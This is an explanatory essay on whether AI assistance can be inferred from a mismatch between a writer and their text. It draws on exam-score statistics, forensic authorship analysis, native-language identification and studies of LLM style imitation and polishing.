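# Can AI assistance be inferred from a mismatch between a writer and a text?

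## What does it mean to infer AI use from a mismatch?

To make a mismatch inference is to conclude that a writer had help because the text seems beyond, or unlike, what they can produce. Teachers do this with essays, editors with submissions, and admissions officers with personal statements. Long before chatbots, people suspected help from a parent, a paid ghostwriter or an uncredited book. Now that anyone can get a competent essay from a chatbot, AI is the obvious source of help to suspect.

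Suppose a student averages 55 out of 100 on supervised work (work done under an invigilator's or teacher's eye). The student then gets 80 on a take-home essay, and the teacher concludes that AI wrote it. The teacher may be right, but has observed only a mark 25 points above the student's baseline, meaning the earlier writing or marks against which someone compares a text. The teacher has inferred the use of AI from that difference.

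A similar mismatch appeared across a whole class in spring 2026, when 86 students in Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown University averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm. His earlier midterms, which he describes as easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. After he moved the final exam into a supervised room, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final. The remaining 59 had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but averaged 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission. Other people attributed the drop to exam nerves, a harder final, or the fact that scores near 100 are more likely to fall than rise.

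Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, quantified those innocent explanations and compared them with the published scores. If both exams measured the same ability, students who did better on the midterm should mostly have done better on the final, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one). The actual correlation was 0.06. Midterm answers that were not the students' own would explain this, and so would a final that tested largely different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores are not enough to determine which of these happened or which students, if any, used AI. They had 59 pairs of scores, whereas the teacher with the essay marked 80 has only one essay and an average, and cannot test for a pattern across a class.

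### Too good compared with what?

A text can be "too good" only relative to some standard, and people who say "she couldn't have written this" tend to switch between three standards.

One baseline is the writer's own earlier work. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the UK's main exam boards, advises teachers in *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) to compare a new piece with work the student did in class or under supervision, looking at spelling, grammar, tone, vocabulary and general level. In *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (2025), Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues automated a version of this. They built writing profiles from students' texts and adapted authorship verification, the task of judging whether one person wrote two texts, to measure how far a new text departs from the profile. They also point out that an author's style may vary on purpose or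 evolve over time. A departure from the baseline is therefore evidence that something changed, but not necessarily that the writer had help. It also matters what the baseline consists of. The teacher in the example has marks, which measure how good the earlier work was, and two essays 25 marks apart can be written in the same style.

A reader may instead judge a text by what they expect from a certain kind of writer, such as a sixteen-year-old, a student from a weak school, or a person writing in a second language. They don't need any of the person's earlier work to do this. JCQ describes an examiner who reported a word-processed script in GCSE Religious Studies, an exam that English pupils usually take at about sixteen. The examiner had noticed frequent American spellings and thought the language and ideas were too sophisticated for a GCSE candidate.

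Readers have expectations about settings as well as about people. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 high school and undergraduate students in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated, and analysed the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for tagging pages as AI-generated. The students pointed to neutrality and missing emotion, while the editors pointed to enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Each group picked out what was out of place in its own setting, and Morgenstern and colleagues call the usual trigger "a perceived mismatch" between a text and its context. They did not check whether any of the identifications were correct, so the study shows what makes readers suspect AI use but not how often they are right.

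Readers also compare a text with typical machine prose, but they hold contradictory ideas of what that prose looks like. Some of the Vermont students took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, and others took the absence of errors as the sign. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, reports a similar split. The marketplace reviewers treated bad grammar as evidence of AI, whereas frequent chatbot users in an earlier experiment had treated flawless grammar that way. AI-text detectors, programs that score a text for its resemblance to language-model output, make this comparison statistically.

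These comparisons can give different answers about the same essay. If the student's older sister wrote the essay marked 80, it would depart from the student's earlier work but might not resemble machine prose. An essay by a student who has always written in tidy formulas could resemble both a chatbot's writing and her own past essays. So a mismatch with the writer's baseline suggests, at most, that the writer had help. Showing that the help came from AI takes separate evidence, because students still have other sources of help. Topaz and Bahl cite a count of student requests to the homework site Chegg in five science and technology subjects, which rose 196 percent between the spring and summer of 2019 and the same months of 2020, before modern chatbots were publicly available.

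Agreement between the comparisons is evidence of AI use, but often weaker evidence than it appears. In the GCSE case, detection software gave the script a high probability of AI use, and after the results came out the school added that the candidate's marks did not fit previous attainment. The candidate, who denied using AI, lost the marks for several components. All three comparisons pointed the same way, but sophisticated vocabulary could have driven more than one of them. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that long words and words from a standard academic list were associated with higher detector scores. Their sample mixed human abstracts with AI rewrites, so it does not isolate the effect in purely human prose. Still, if a reader finds the vocabulary too advanced and a detector responds to the same vocabulary, one feature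 may be counted twice. The fact from outside the text was that the school had failed to disable internet access on the candidate's word processor, which showed that the candidate had an opportunity to use AI.

### What counts as AI help

The claim "AI wrote it" is vague because it can refer to many kinds of AI use. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a mathematical scientist's essay on AI detection, describes one writer who asks AI only to correct the grammar, another who accepts an AI outline and writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rebuilds each paragraph. The claim could also refer to translating a text with AI or pasting in a complete AI answer. It helps to reserve "AI-generated" for text whose words come mostly from a language model, and "AI-assisted" for text by a person who used AI for some part of the work.

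Students do all of these things. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report a poll of 1,054 UK undergraduates, of whom 94 percent had used generative AI to help with assessed work:

| Use of AI in assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text, then editing it | 25% | 23% |
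| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

Forensic linguists, who study language as evidence, already had terms for dividing up the work of writing. Grant's *Approaching questions in forensic authorship analysis* uses Harold Love's scheme, which splits authorship into precursory (supplying sources and ideas), executive (composing the words), revisionary (editing them) and declarative (putting one's name to the result) roles. A student can hold the declarative role and share any of the others with an AI tool.

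Different kinds of help leave different traces, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. If a student takes an outline from a chatbot but writes every sentence alone, the essay contains none of the model's sentences. Polishing changes the wording throughout but leaves the argument the same. Karr and colleagues had a language model rewrite 642 published research abstracts to improve the prose. Of two commercial detectors, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the rewrites, depending on the years the abstracts came from, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Karr and colleagues interpret these flags as evidence that a model affected the wording, not as evidence of who owns the ideas.

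Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, got a much lower figure from the same two products. They tested reviews of scientific papers written with five levels of AI help, from fully human to fully generated, and the detectors labelled only about 3 percent of the polished ones "AI". Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each study treated as polishing and what it counted as AI. Saha and colleagues told the model to preserve the content and counted only the label "AI", excluding a separate label, "Mixed". Karr and colleagues allowed freer rewriting and counted every score above a halfway threshold. A detector's accuracy on polished text therefore depends on whether polished text is supposed to count as AI.

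Suppose a detector flags the essay marked 80. The flag is evidence about the wording, but the extra 25 marks may have come mostly from a better argument. A student who read for three weeks and then ran the final draft through an AI editing tool could get both the higher mark and the flag. A teacher who combined the two would have a strong-looking but mistaken case that AI wrote the essay.

### From resemblance to a broken rule

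Schnell divides the reasoning behind an accusation into four successive claims: that the text statistically resembles machine writing, that it came from a machine, that this particular person used AI, and that this person broke a rule. None of these claims implies the next, so each step needs further evidence or assumptions.

A reader or a detector can judge from the page whether a text resembles AI writing. Inferring that AI produced it also requires knowing how often people write that way unaided. Schnell notes that certainty about the source would require a text that no human could have produced, which is a bold claim to make about ordinary prose. In the Brown case, the better evidence about the source was that many of the papers proved one result by the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it his questions.

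Even if we know the source of an argument for certain, we may not know what a given student did. Study partners in Serrano's class handed in essentially identical papers with identical errors, so a machine's argument could have reached a student through a friend. A claim about what a person did needs evidence linking that person to the tool, such as drafts, notes, a revision history or an admission. Forensic scientists separate questions of source, activity and offence for the same reason, and *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* extends that hierarchy to all forensic disciplines. In *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall (2026) give the example of your DNA being found on the handle of a knife used in a stabbing. Even if everyone agrees that the DNA is yours, you may have stabbed the victim or you may have shaken hands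 with the person who did.

Whether the person broke a rule depends on what the rule was. The machine-learning conference ICML barred its 2025 reviewers from using language models at all, but ICLR, another such conference, let its 2026 reviewers use them to polish their own prose. Polishing a review with a language model would therefore have broken ICML's rule but not ICLR's. JCQ reports the case of an A-level art student who researched in their own language and put the material into English with DeepL, an AI translation tool. The student said they had not known that DeepL used AI but admitted the translation, so no one had to infer where the text came from or what the student had done. The student received zero marks for the component because the rules required students to acknowledge such tools.

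The teacher with the essay marked 80 has skipped the start of this chain, because nobody has compared the essay with machine prose. The teacher found that the essay differs from what the student usually achieves and went straight to a claim about what the student did.

### The statistical terms

Since no link in the chain is certain, we need to ask how strongly a given piece of evidence supports the conclusion that AI was used. Suppose a school treats any jump of 25 marks as a sign of AI, and that such a jump occurs in 30 of every 100 essays written by AI and 5 of every 100 written by students alone (these numbers are invented). The sign's sensitivity, the share of AI-written essays it catches, is 30 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of essays written without AI that it wrongly marks, is 5 percent. Dividing 30 by 5 gives a likelihood ratio of 6, which means the jump is six times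 as probable if AI wrote the essay as it is if the student wrote it alone.

That does not make it six times more probable that AI wrote the essay than that the student did. The probability that this student used AI, given the evidence, is the posterior probability, and it also depends on the base rate, meaning how common AI use is in the student's group. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), a paper on authorship verification, states this in the form forensic scientists use, where the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The same jump in marks should therefore worry a teacher less in a class where hardly anyone uses AI than in one where most students do.

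The base rate of AI use depends on what counts as use. In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, 94 percent of students had used AI for some kind of help with assessed work, but only 12 percent had included AI text directly. Both figures count students who have ever done it, so they are higher than the share of essays involved. A teacher who reasons that AI probably wrote an essay because nearly all students use AI is applying the base rate for any help, such as asking a chatbot to explain a concept, to ghostwriting.

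## What can a text reveal about the person who wrote it?

The examiner who thought a GCSE script too sophisticated for its candidate was relying on assumptions about how sixteen-year-olds write. Forensic linguists try to develop such assumptions carefully and test them. In *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Roemling and Grieve (2024) divide the work into three tasks. In authorship profiling, an analyst estimates traits of an unknown writer, such as age or home region, from the text alone. In authorship attribution, the analyst chooses the likeliest writer from a list of candidates. In authorship verification, the analyst judges whether a particular person wrote the text, as a teacher tries to do informally when comparing an essay with a student's earlier work.

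A profiler infers what kind of person wrote a text. The examiner reasoned in the opposite direction, from knowing roughly what kind of person the candidate was to doubting that such a person could have written the text. Both are assuming that a person's traits are linked to the way they write. If that link is weak, a profiler will describe the wrong kind of person and an examiner will suspect the wrong candidate.

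### Guessing a writer's native language

A text can be a fairly good guide to its writer's native language, because people carry habits from their first language into their second. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, examined the English abstracts of research papers by authors from different countries. In papers published up to 2015, Japanese, Chinese and Korean authors, whose languages have no equivalents of "the" and "a", used these words less often than others did. French, German and Italian authors tended to use more subordinate clauses.

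A computer can find thousands of smaller habits like these. *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest in which 17 teams wrote programs to try to identify people's native languages from their essays for TOEFL, an English exam for university applicants. The organisers supplied 11,000 essays for training, 1,000 from speakers of each of 11 languages, and tested the programs on 1,100 new ones. The essays averaged 316 words.

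Most of the programs worked in much the same way. They counted how often each word occurred in an essay, as well as each sequence of two or three words, each short run of letters, and each pattern of grammatical categories, such as an adjective followed by a noun. Runs of letters reflect spelling habits and word endings as well as vocabulary. The programs learned from the training essays how strongly each count was associated with each language. They then scored a new essay for all 11 languages and chose the language with the highest score.

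The best program was right 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 9.1 percent for random guessing. A program that counted only single words reached 71 percent. Spelling mistakes, which a human reader might notice first, seem to have added little. Two teams reported that features based on them did not help, although one of the top programs included them.

Language models can now identify a writer's native language without any special training. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 reached 91.7 percent accuracy on the same kind of essays, higher than any earlier system, while GPT-3.5 reached 74 percent. In *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024), five models with downloadable weights scored between 13.6 and 75.8 percent. The gap between these models and GPT-4 raises the possibility that the test essays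 were in GPT-4's training data.

These tests are easier than the task a teacher or detective faces. The programs had to choose among only 11 languages, and every writer was a native speaker of one of them. An essay's topic can also affect the result. One team's program became considerably less accurate when the team left essays on certain exam questions out of the training data, so it had probably learned how people from each country answered those questions. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models, which may rely on names, places or cultural stereotypes. If an essay mentions Istanbul, for instance, a model might label the writer a Turkish speaker without any evidence from the grammar. Keeping the linguistic features separate until late in the analysis, as forensic linguists do, made the models more consistent.

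Accuracy also falls when the writers are good at English. Utami and Sasano trained language models to sort research abstracts into eight groups, including American and British English. The researchers had to estimate the authors' native languages from names and affiliations.

| Test | Possible answers | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays, best program in 2013 | 11 | 9.1% | 83.6% |
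| Learner essays, best program in 2017 | 11 | 9.1% | 88.2% |
| Learner essays, GPT-4 in 2023 | 11 | 9.1% | 91.7% |
| Abstracts published up to 2015 | 8 | 12.5% | 72.8% |
| Abstracts published 2016–2022 | 8 | 12.5% | 65.0% |
| Abstracts published 2023–2025 | 8 | 12.5% | 63.3% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano suspect machine translation, which improved sharply around 2016, though they acknowledge other possible causes, such as changes in what people write about. Either way, a teacher who expects a Japanese student's English to contain certain telltale habits is relying on a pattern that was already fading among skilled writers. The absence of those habits is poor evidence that a chatbot wrote the essay. (Whether AI-text detectors treat non-native writers fairly is a separate problem.)

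### Guessing age and education

Age is harder to infer from a text. Researchers have run contests to predict age and gender from text since at least 2013, according to *SPARC* (2026), a paper on profiling people from transcribed speech. More recently, Staab and colleagues used 520 real Reddit profiles to show that language models can infer personal attributes from people's posts. But a person's posts may mention a job, a school or a child, and a single essay on an assigned topic usually gives fewer such clues.

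Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six language models to match three students to their writing with only a short answer from each. The students, a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, had answered an extra-credit question about happiness by hand in a community-college biology course. The 17-year-old wrote formally that happiness has many interpretations and that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy. The 45-year-old wrote jokingly about season tickets to hockey games.

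Three of the six models did no better than chance, or slightly worse, while reporting average confidence between 73 and 88 percent. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 90 percent of trials, compared with 67 percent for random guessing. Claude Fable 5 did much better, matching that answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials. But when Lee withheld the three labels and asked for an age, Fable 5 came close to the right one only 26 percent of the time, and no model exceeded 33 percent. Much of Fable 5's earlier success must have come from ruling out the other two people.

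Context also affected the guesses. Fable 5 became significantly less accurate when Lee said the answers came from a community-college biology final. Reminding the models that people may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, helped two of the stronger models and had no detectable effect on the three weakest. Lee chose these three texts because they go against stereotype, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models get age wrong in general. It does show how the mistake happens. The models mistook formality for maturity when a teenager wrote the way teenagers are expected to write for teachers, and the GCSE examiner could have done the same.

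Education is the trait closest to what teachers care about, and the best-known example of an expert inferring it from a text involves a ransom note. The expert, the linguist Roger Shuy, describes the case in *Crime Solvers' Tool Kit*, an essay on research he first published in 2001. Kidnappers had left a note on the doorstep of a missing girl's parents, telling them to leave $10,000 in cash in a "trash kan on the devil strip" at a certain street corner. The writer also spelled "cops" as "kops" and "daughter" as "dautter".

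Shuy concluded that the writer was an educated person pretending to have little schooling. The writer had spelled "precious", "diaper" and "watching" correctly and used normal punctuation throughout. Shuy also thought that "kan", "kops" and "dautter" were not mistakes that less-educated people usually make. The phrase "devil strip", meaning the grass between the sidewalk and the curb, is local to the area around Akron, Ohio. The police had one well-educated man from Akron on their list of suspects, and he confessed.

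People have altered the story in retelling it. Michigan Public (2025) places it in Illinois in the 1970s, but Shuy's essay gives neither a state nor a decade, and says he changed some names and places for confidentiality. The broadcaster's version also spells "can" correctly, which removes one of the clues about the writer's education. Roemling and Grieve keep the misspelling and say that the phrase "devil strip" broke the case. Shuy's claim is more modest, since he uses profiles only to narrow a list of suspects and leaves the rest of the investigation to others. Plenty of educated men come from Akron, and the description singled one out only because the police had already drawn up a short list.

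Shuy's essay describes other successes, but some of the reasoning behind them looks shaky. He judged that a man had written a note left near a train bombing, partly because it contained no hedging and no phrases like "I'm so happy". He was right, but many women write without hedging. In Lee's experiment, the three weakest models usually attributed the teenager's hedged answer to the 28-year-old woman. A handful of solved cases can't show how often an expert's reading fails, because failed profiles are rarely written about. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) explains that US federal judges consider whether a technique has a known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence.

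### Comparing two texts

Verification avoids much of this because the analyst needs a sample of the person's own writing rather than a theory of how teenagers or Ohioans write.

Linguists who study authorship assume that each person has an idiolect, a personal version of the language that stays stable enough to recognise. Few people share the same combination of choices, even though each choice may be common. Mikros gives the example of the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the US mail. Twelve expressions, including "clearly", "presumably" and "at any rate", linked his manifesto to the writings of Ted Kaczynski. Analysts also look closely at function words such as "of", "but" and "the". People use these words constantly and mostly without thinking, so they are hard to fake, and they depend less on the topic than nouns do.

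The murder of Debbie Starbuck shows why a writer's habits are harder to copy than the visible features of their writing. Her husband Jamie killed her and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, so he imitated this, but he used more than she ever had. Roemling and Grieve describe how linguists found that he put them in the same grammatical positions as in his own emails, while Debbie had used hers differently.

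Software can make this kind of comparison and attach a number to it. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested six methods, including one called LambdaG. It begins by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their grammatical category, while keeping function words and punctuation. From a person's known writing it builds a statistical model of which words and labels tend to follow which. It builds similar models from other people's writing. Then it calculates how probable the disputed text is under each:

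λ = log [ P(disputed text, given this person's grammar) ÷ P(disputed text, given other people's grammar) ]

A positive score favours the person as the author, and a negative score favours someone else. To interpret the size of the score, analysts run the method on pairs of texts whose authorship they already know. They can then convert the score into a calibrated likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the score is if the texts share an author with how probable it is if they have different authors.

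Under good conditions these comparisons work well. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, trained verification models on human-written emails, blogs, news articles and Reddit posts, and the models judged 87.7 to 91.4 percent of cases correctly. A simpler measure of style placed a text closest to its writer's own profile only 69 to 82 percent of the time, and the remaining texts looked more like somebody else's work. Wang and colleagues trained and tested within one genre at a time, which a teacher often can't do.

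The amount of text makes a large difference. In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) tested LUAR, an authorship verification model, on blog posts averaging about 200 words. LUAR scored a pair of texts by the same author higher than a pair by different authors 76 percent of the time with single posts and 96 percent of the time with five posts combined, where chance would be 50 percent. A paragraph on a course forum is therefore much weaker evidence about a student than a folder of essays.

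Texts on the same topic share vocabulary, which a program may mistake for a sign of shared authorship. LambdaG uses labels to guard against this. The effect of genre is harder to remove, because the same person may use contractions and short sentences in an email but not in a lab report. Zeng and Nini note that LUAR performs considerably worse when the genre changes, even though its designers wanted it to work across topics. A personal reflection is therefore a poor baseline for a teacher assessing who wrote a research essay.

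Style also changes with time. In Andrea Nini's theory of idiolect, which Mikros summarises, a person's grammar at any moment consists of the chunks of language they have used often enough to produce automatically, and this set keeps changing throughout life. It is less clear how quickly a student's style changes. Wang and colleagues point out that research on changing style mostly follows novelists and public figures over long periods, and they assume that everyday writing stays fairly stable. That seems reasonable for office emails, but less so for the essays of a first-year student who is being taught to write differently.

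### What the number meant for Emily

In 2023 a likelihood ratio of this kind helped defend a first-year student at a London university. Her barrister, Daniel Sokol, gives her side of the case in *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI* (2023), where he calls her Emily. She had handed in a 1,300-word essay on a film by Pedro Almodóvar. Turnitin, a company whose software many universities use to check student work, reported that AI had generated 64 percent of the essay. The markers gave her zero and put an offence on her record before hearing from her. The department later said the penalty would apply only if she didn't contest the allegation.

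Emily said she had never used ChatGPT. Three free detectors classified her essay as human-written, but Sokol expected a panel to dismiss them as untested. He therefore sent samples of her writing to Nini, a forensic linguist at the University of Manchester. Nini concluded that the similarities between the samples and the essay were 178 times more likely if Emily had written the essay than if she hadn't.

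As with the jump in marks, the odds that Emily wrote the essay also depend on the odds beforehand, so this result does not by itself make them 178 to 1. Suppose a panel member had been 90 percent sure that AI wrote it, which is odds of 9 to 1 against her. Multiplying by 178 gives about 20 to 1 in her favour, or a 95 percent chance that she was the author. For someone who had been 99 percent sure that AI wrote it, the report should have raised the chance that she was the author from 1 percent to about 64 percent.

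The ratio also depends on what "if she hadn't" means. Methods like LambdaG usually compare a person with other human writers, but Emily was accused of submitting a chatbot's writing. Sokol doesn't say which comparison the report used. Zeng and Nini later found that verification methods mostly reject chatbot text, even text meant to imitate the person, so the distinction may matter less than it seems. A close match to Emily's habits would then be surprising if either a classmate or ChatGPT had written the text.

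However good the method, if a chatbot had also helped with the earlier samples, a match would prove only that Emily had help both times. Samples of supervised work would therefore be the best comparison. The ratio also can't show where the ideas came from.

The committee dropped its concerns, imposed no penalty and left no note on Emily's record. Its message referred only to "the evidence provided", which also included her essay notes and a detailed statement. So we don't know how much the 178 influenced the decision, or whether anyone on the committee interpreted it correctly.

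### Imitation and polish

If verification can clear a student, the obvious way to defeat it is to ask a chatbot to imitate the student's style. Several researchers have tried this, and through 2025 the imitations were mostly poor.

Sawant gave a language model, Qwen 3, posts by 50 bloggers, or descriptions of their style, and had it write new posts in their voices. On LUAR's similarity scale, two sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the blogger they were imitating, so they were less similar to that blogger's posts than a different blogger's posts were on average. Sawant also asked a second language model whether one person could have written both texts. It answered yes for 36 percent of the imitations made by the most successful method, but for only 30 percent of the bloggers'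 genuine posts. This is a reason for caution about asking a chatbot whether the same student wrote two essays.

Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people. Six verification methods rejected most of the imitations, and elaborate prompts were no more reliable than a one-sentence request. Some methods rejected the imitations more often than they rejected real texts by other people, probably because the model varied its vocabulary too much. People repeat themselves, and their favourite phrases help make them recognisable.

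Wang and colleagues tested six models on more than 400 everyday authors and found that the models were better at imitating news articles and emails, which follow conventions, than blogs and forum posts. Student essays have strong conventions too, and Zeng and Nini cite work by Jemama and Kumar in which models imitated academic essays successfully after seeing a few examples. All these tests used models that are now at least a year old, and simple prompting rather than retraining on a person's writing. Mikros reports signs that newer models are getting closer to human style. A student today may well get a better imitation of their own essays than these results suggest.

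A student may instead write the essay and ask a chatbot to improve it. The style then moves away from the student's own, even though the content is theirs. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories. All three models changed 13 measures of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 percent, commas rose by 67 percent and words got longer. "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9".

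van Nuenen then checked whether a program could match each rewritten story to its original by style. It succeeded for 14.3 percent of the GPT-5.4 rewrites, 1.7 percent of the Claude rewrites and 1.0 percent of the Gemini rewrites, when guessing would have got 0.3 percent. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. The meaning survived much better than the style did.

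Polishing distorts profiles as well. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that polishing reduced the variation in writing complexity between texts by 21 to 50 percent and made it harder to infer traits such as personality or political leaning. When Utami and Sasano had GPT-4o rewrite their oldest abstracts, the share of British authors that one classifier could identify fell from 56 percent to 11 percent, and more of the abstracts looked American. American spellings in a British teenager's essay may therefore come from an AI editing tool, but they can't show whether the tool wrote the essay or tidied it.

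### Style and ability

Even an accurate profile describes a class of writers. Sixteen-year-olds may seldom use a certain kind of sentence, but the candidate may be one of those who do. Verification does concern an individual, but it leaves out what usually makes a teacher suspicious. LambdaG removes nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs before comparing texts, and a better argument would show in those words.

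Suppose a linguist compares a student's essay, marked 80, with the student's earlier work. If the style matches, the student probably composed the sentences, although a chatbot or an older sister may have supplied the argument. If it doesn't match, the cause could be a ghostwriter, an editing tool or a first attempt at a new genre. The teacher can't tell from either result whether the student could have earned an 80 alone.

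Shuy's reading of the ransom note comes closer to measuring ability, but it can show only that a writer has a skill, not that they lack it. Someone who spells "precious" and "diaper" correctly without help can spell, but someone who writes "kan" may be able to spell too. The same applies to a student's baseline. An average mark of 55 on supervised work shows that the student could do that well on those occasions, not the most they might do with three weeks and a library.

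## How much does one person's work normally vary in quality?

A mark of 80 from a student who averages 55 is suspicious only if students rarely produce such a gap on their own. The most useful figures on this predate chatbots. In *Can we detect contract cheating using existing assessment data* (2017), Clare, Walker and Hobson searched a year of results from an Australian law school for students who might have paid someone to write their essays. They had 3,798 course results from 1,459 students. Most courses combined an essay or report written at home with a supervised exam. Clare and colleagues converted both marks to percentages and subtracted the supervised mark from the unsupervised one.

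On average, students did 4.4 percentage points better on the unsupervised work. The gap between a student's two marks had a standard deviation of 14.9 points. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average, so it was ordinary for a student to do 10 points worse on the essay than in the exam, or 19 points better.

Clare and colleagues then wrote five rules for identifying unusual gaps. Four were based on academics' opinions about which combinations of marks looked odd, and one was based on the distribution of the gaps. In this table, U is the unsupervised mark and S is the supervised mark.

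| Rule | Results caught | Results with the reverse pattern | Catches 80 against 55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U is 70 or more, S is 50 or less | 4.6% | 1.2% | No |
| U is at least 25 points above S | 8.1% | 2.6% | Yes |
| U is 80 or more and at least 40 points above S | 0.7% | 0.1% | No |
| U is 60 or more, S is 30 or less | 0.7% | 0.4% | No |
| The gap is beyond a statistical cut-off (about 29 points) | 5.0% | 4.9% | No |

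The essay marked 80 breaks only the 25-point rule. Its gap is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and 8.1 percent of the results, or one in twelve, had a gap at least that large. At that rate, a teacher with a class of 30 should expect two or three. (The fit is not exact, because the teacher's 55 is an average of several marks and the law school figures compare one exam with one essay.)

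In the other direction, 2.6 percent of results were at least 25 points better in the exam. A bell curve with the same average and spread would put about 8 percent of results at least 25 points better in the essay and 2.4 percent at least 25 points better in the exam, which is almost exactly what Clare and colleagues found. If a large group of students had been buying essays, there might be noticeably more big gaps in favour of the essay than the curve predicts. There was no such surplus, although a small group could be hidden in the ordinary variation.

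Clare and colleagues put more weight on repeated gaps, noting that contract cheats tend to be repeat offenders. They found 31 students, 2.1 percent of the total, with a gap of 25 points or more in at least two units. But if the same number of large gaps had been spread among students at random, about 28 students would have had two or more. Four students had a large gap in three of their four units, which would rarely happen by chance but would be expected of a student who writes well and consistently does badly in exams.

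No student in the data had confessed to cheating or been found guilty of it, so Clare and colleagues accept that their rules may measure something else. They also accept that the rules miss any student who cheats but does well enough in the exam. They thought 3 percent was a reasonable guess at how many students buy work. Even if all of those students had bought an essay in every unit and shown a large gap each time, they would account for less than half of the 8.1 percent.

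### The assignment may explain the gap

A gap that was normal in one unit could be extraordinary in another. In one law unit, the average gap was 19.8 points, and 43 percent of students did at least 25 points better on the unsupervised work. In another law unit, the average was 9.4 points with a standard deviation of 5.5, and none of the 59 students had a gap that reached 25 points. In a third, students averaged 15.5 points worse on the unsupervised work.

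Clare and colleagues suggest that essays in the units with large gaps were easy to buy. They also acknowledge that the exams may have been too hard or badly matched to the course. Either way, a teacher needs to know how the other students' essay marks compared with their exam marks. If most of the class scored 20 points higher on the essay than on the exam, a 25-point gap is weak evidence against any one student.

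### Two exams by the same student

Some variation remains even when the conditions stay the same. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, compared students' marks on supervised exams from the first and second halves of ordinary semesters at a large American university. The correlation was 0.74, so students' rankings mostly stayed similar, but some students moved up or down considerably.

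Topaz and Bahl's model of the Brown exams, which assumes almost the same correlation, shows what that means in marks. In the model, a student's mark varies from one sitting to the next with a standard deviation of 7 points, because of sleep, slips and luck with the questions. This chance variation affects both marks, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 7 × √2, or about 10 points. Two supervised exams would differ by 25 points or more, in either direction, only about 1 percent of the time. The wider spread at the law school suggests that, besides varying from day to day, students differ in how well they handle essays compared with exams.

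Chan and Ahn also compared supervised and unsupervised exams in 18 courses that the pandemic moved online halfway through the spring of 2020. Among about 2,000 students, scores on the two kinds of exam had a correlation of 0.59. Chan and Ahn concluded that cheating was either uncommon or not much help. Newton objected that marks were higher online, by 0.4 standard deviations according to Chan and Ahn's own supplementary analysis. In *Reply to Newton*, Chan and Ahn (2023) answered that instructors can correct for a general rise by moving the grade boundaries, and that what matters is whether the exams rank students similarly.

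Both figures matter to a teacher judging one student. The general rise is the gap to expect from any student. In a class whose marks have a standard deviation of 14, a rise of 0.4 standard deviations is about 6 points, close to the law school's 4.4. The correlation of 0.59 means that a particular student's gap may be quite far from that.

### Innocent causes

The most obvious innocent reason for a person's work to vary in quality is a difference in time and access to books. In *Observations of Cheating Behaviours in Online Examinations and Tools for Mitigation*, Castro, Manoharan and colleagues describe University of Auckland courses in which about 45 percent of students got an A or B in supervised exams in 2019, and nearly 90 percent did in online exams in 2020. Some of those students cheated, and the university's computer scientists identified more than 60 suspected cases from location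 records. But the online exams were also open-book and gave students more time, and Castro and colleagues say that cheating cannot explain the whole rise.

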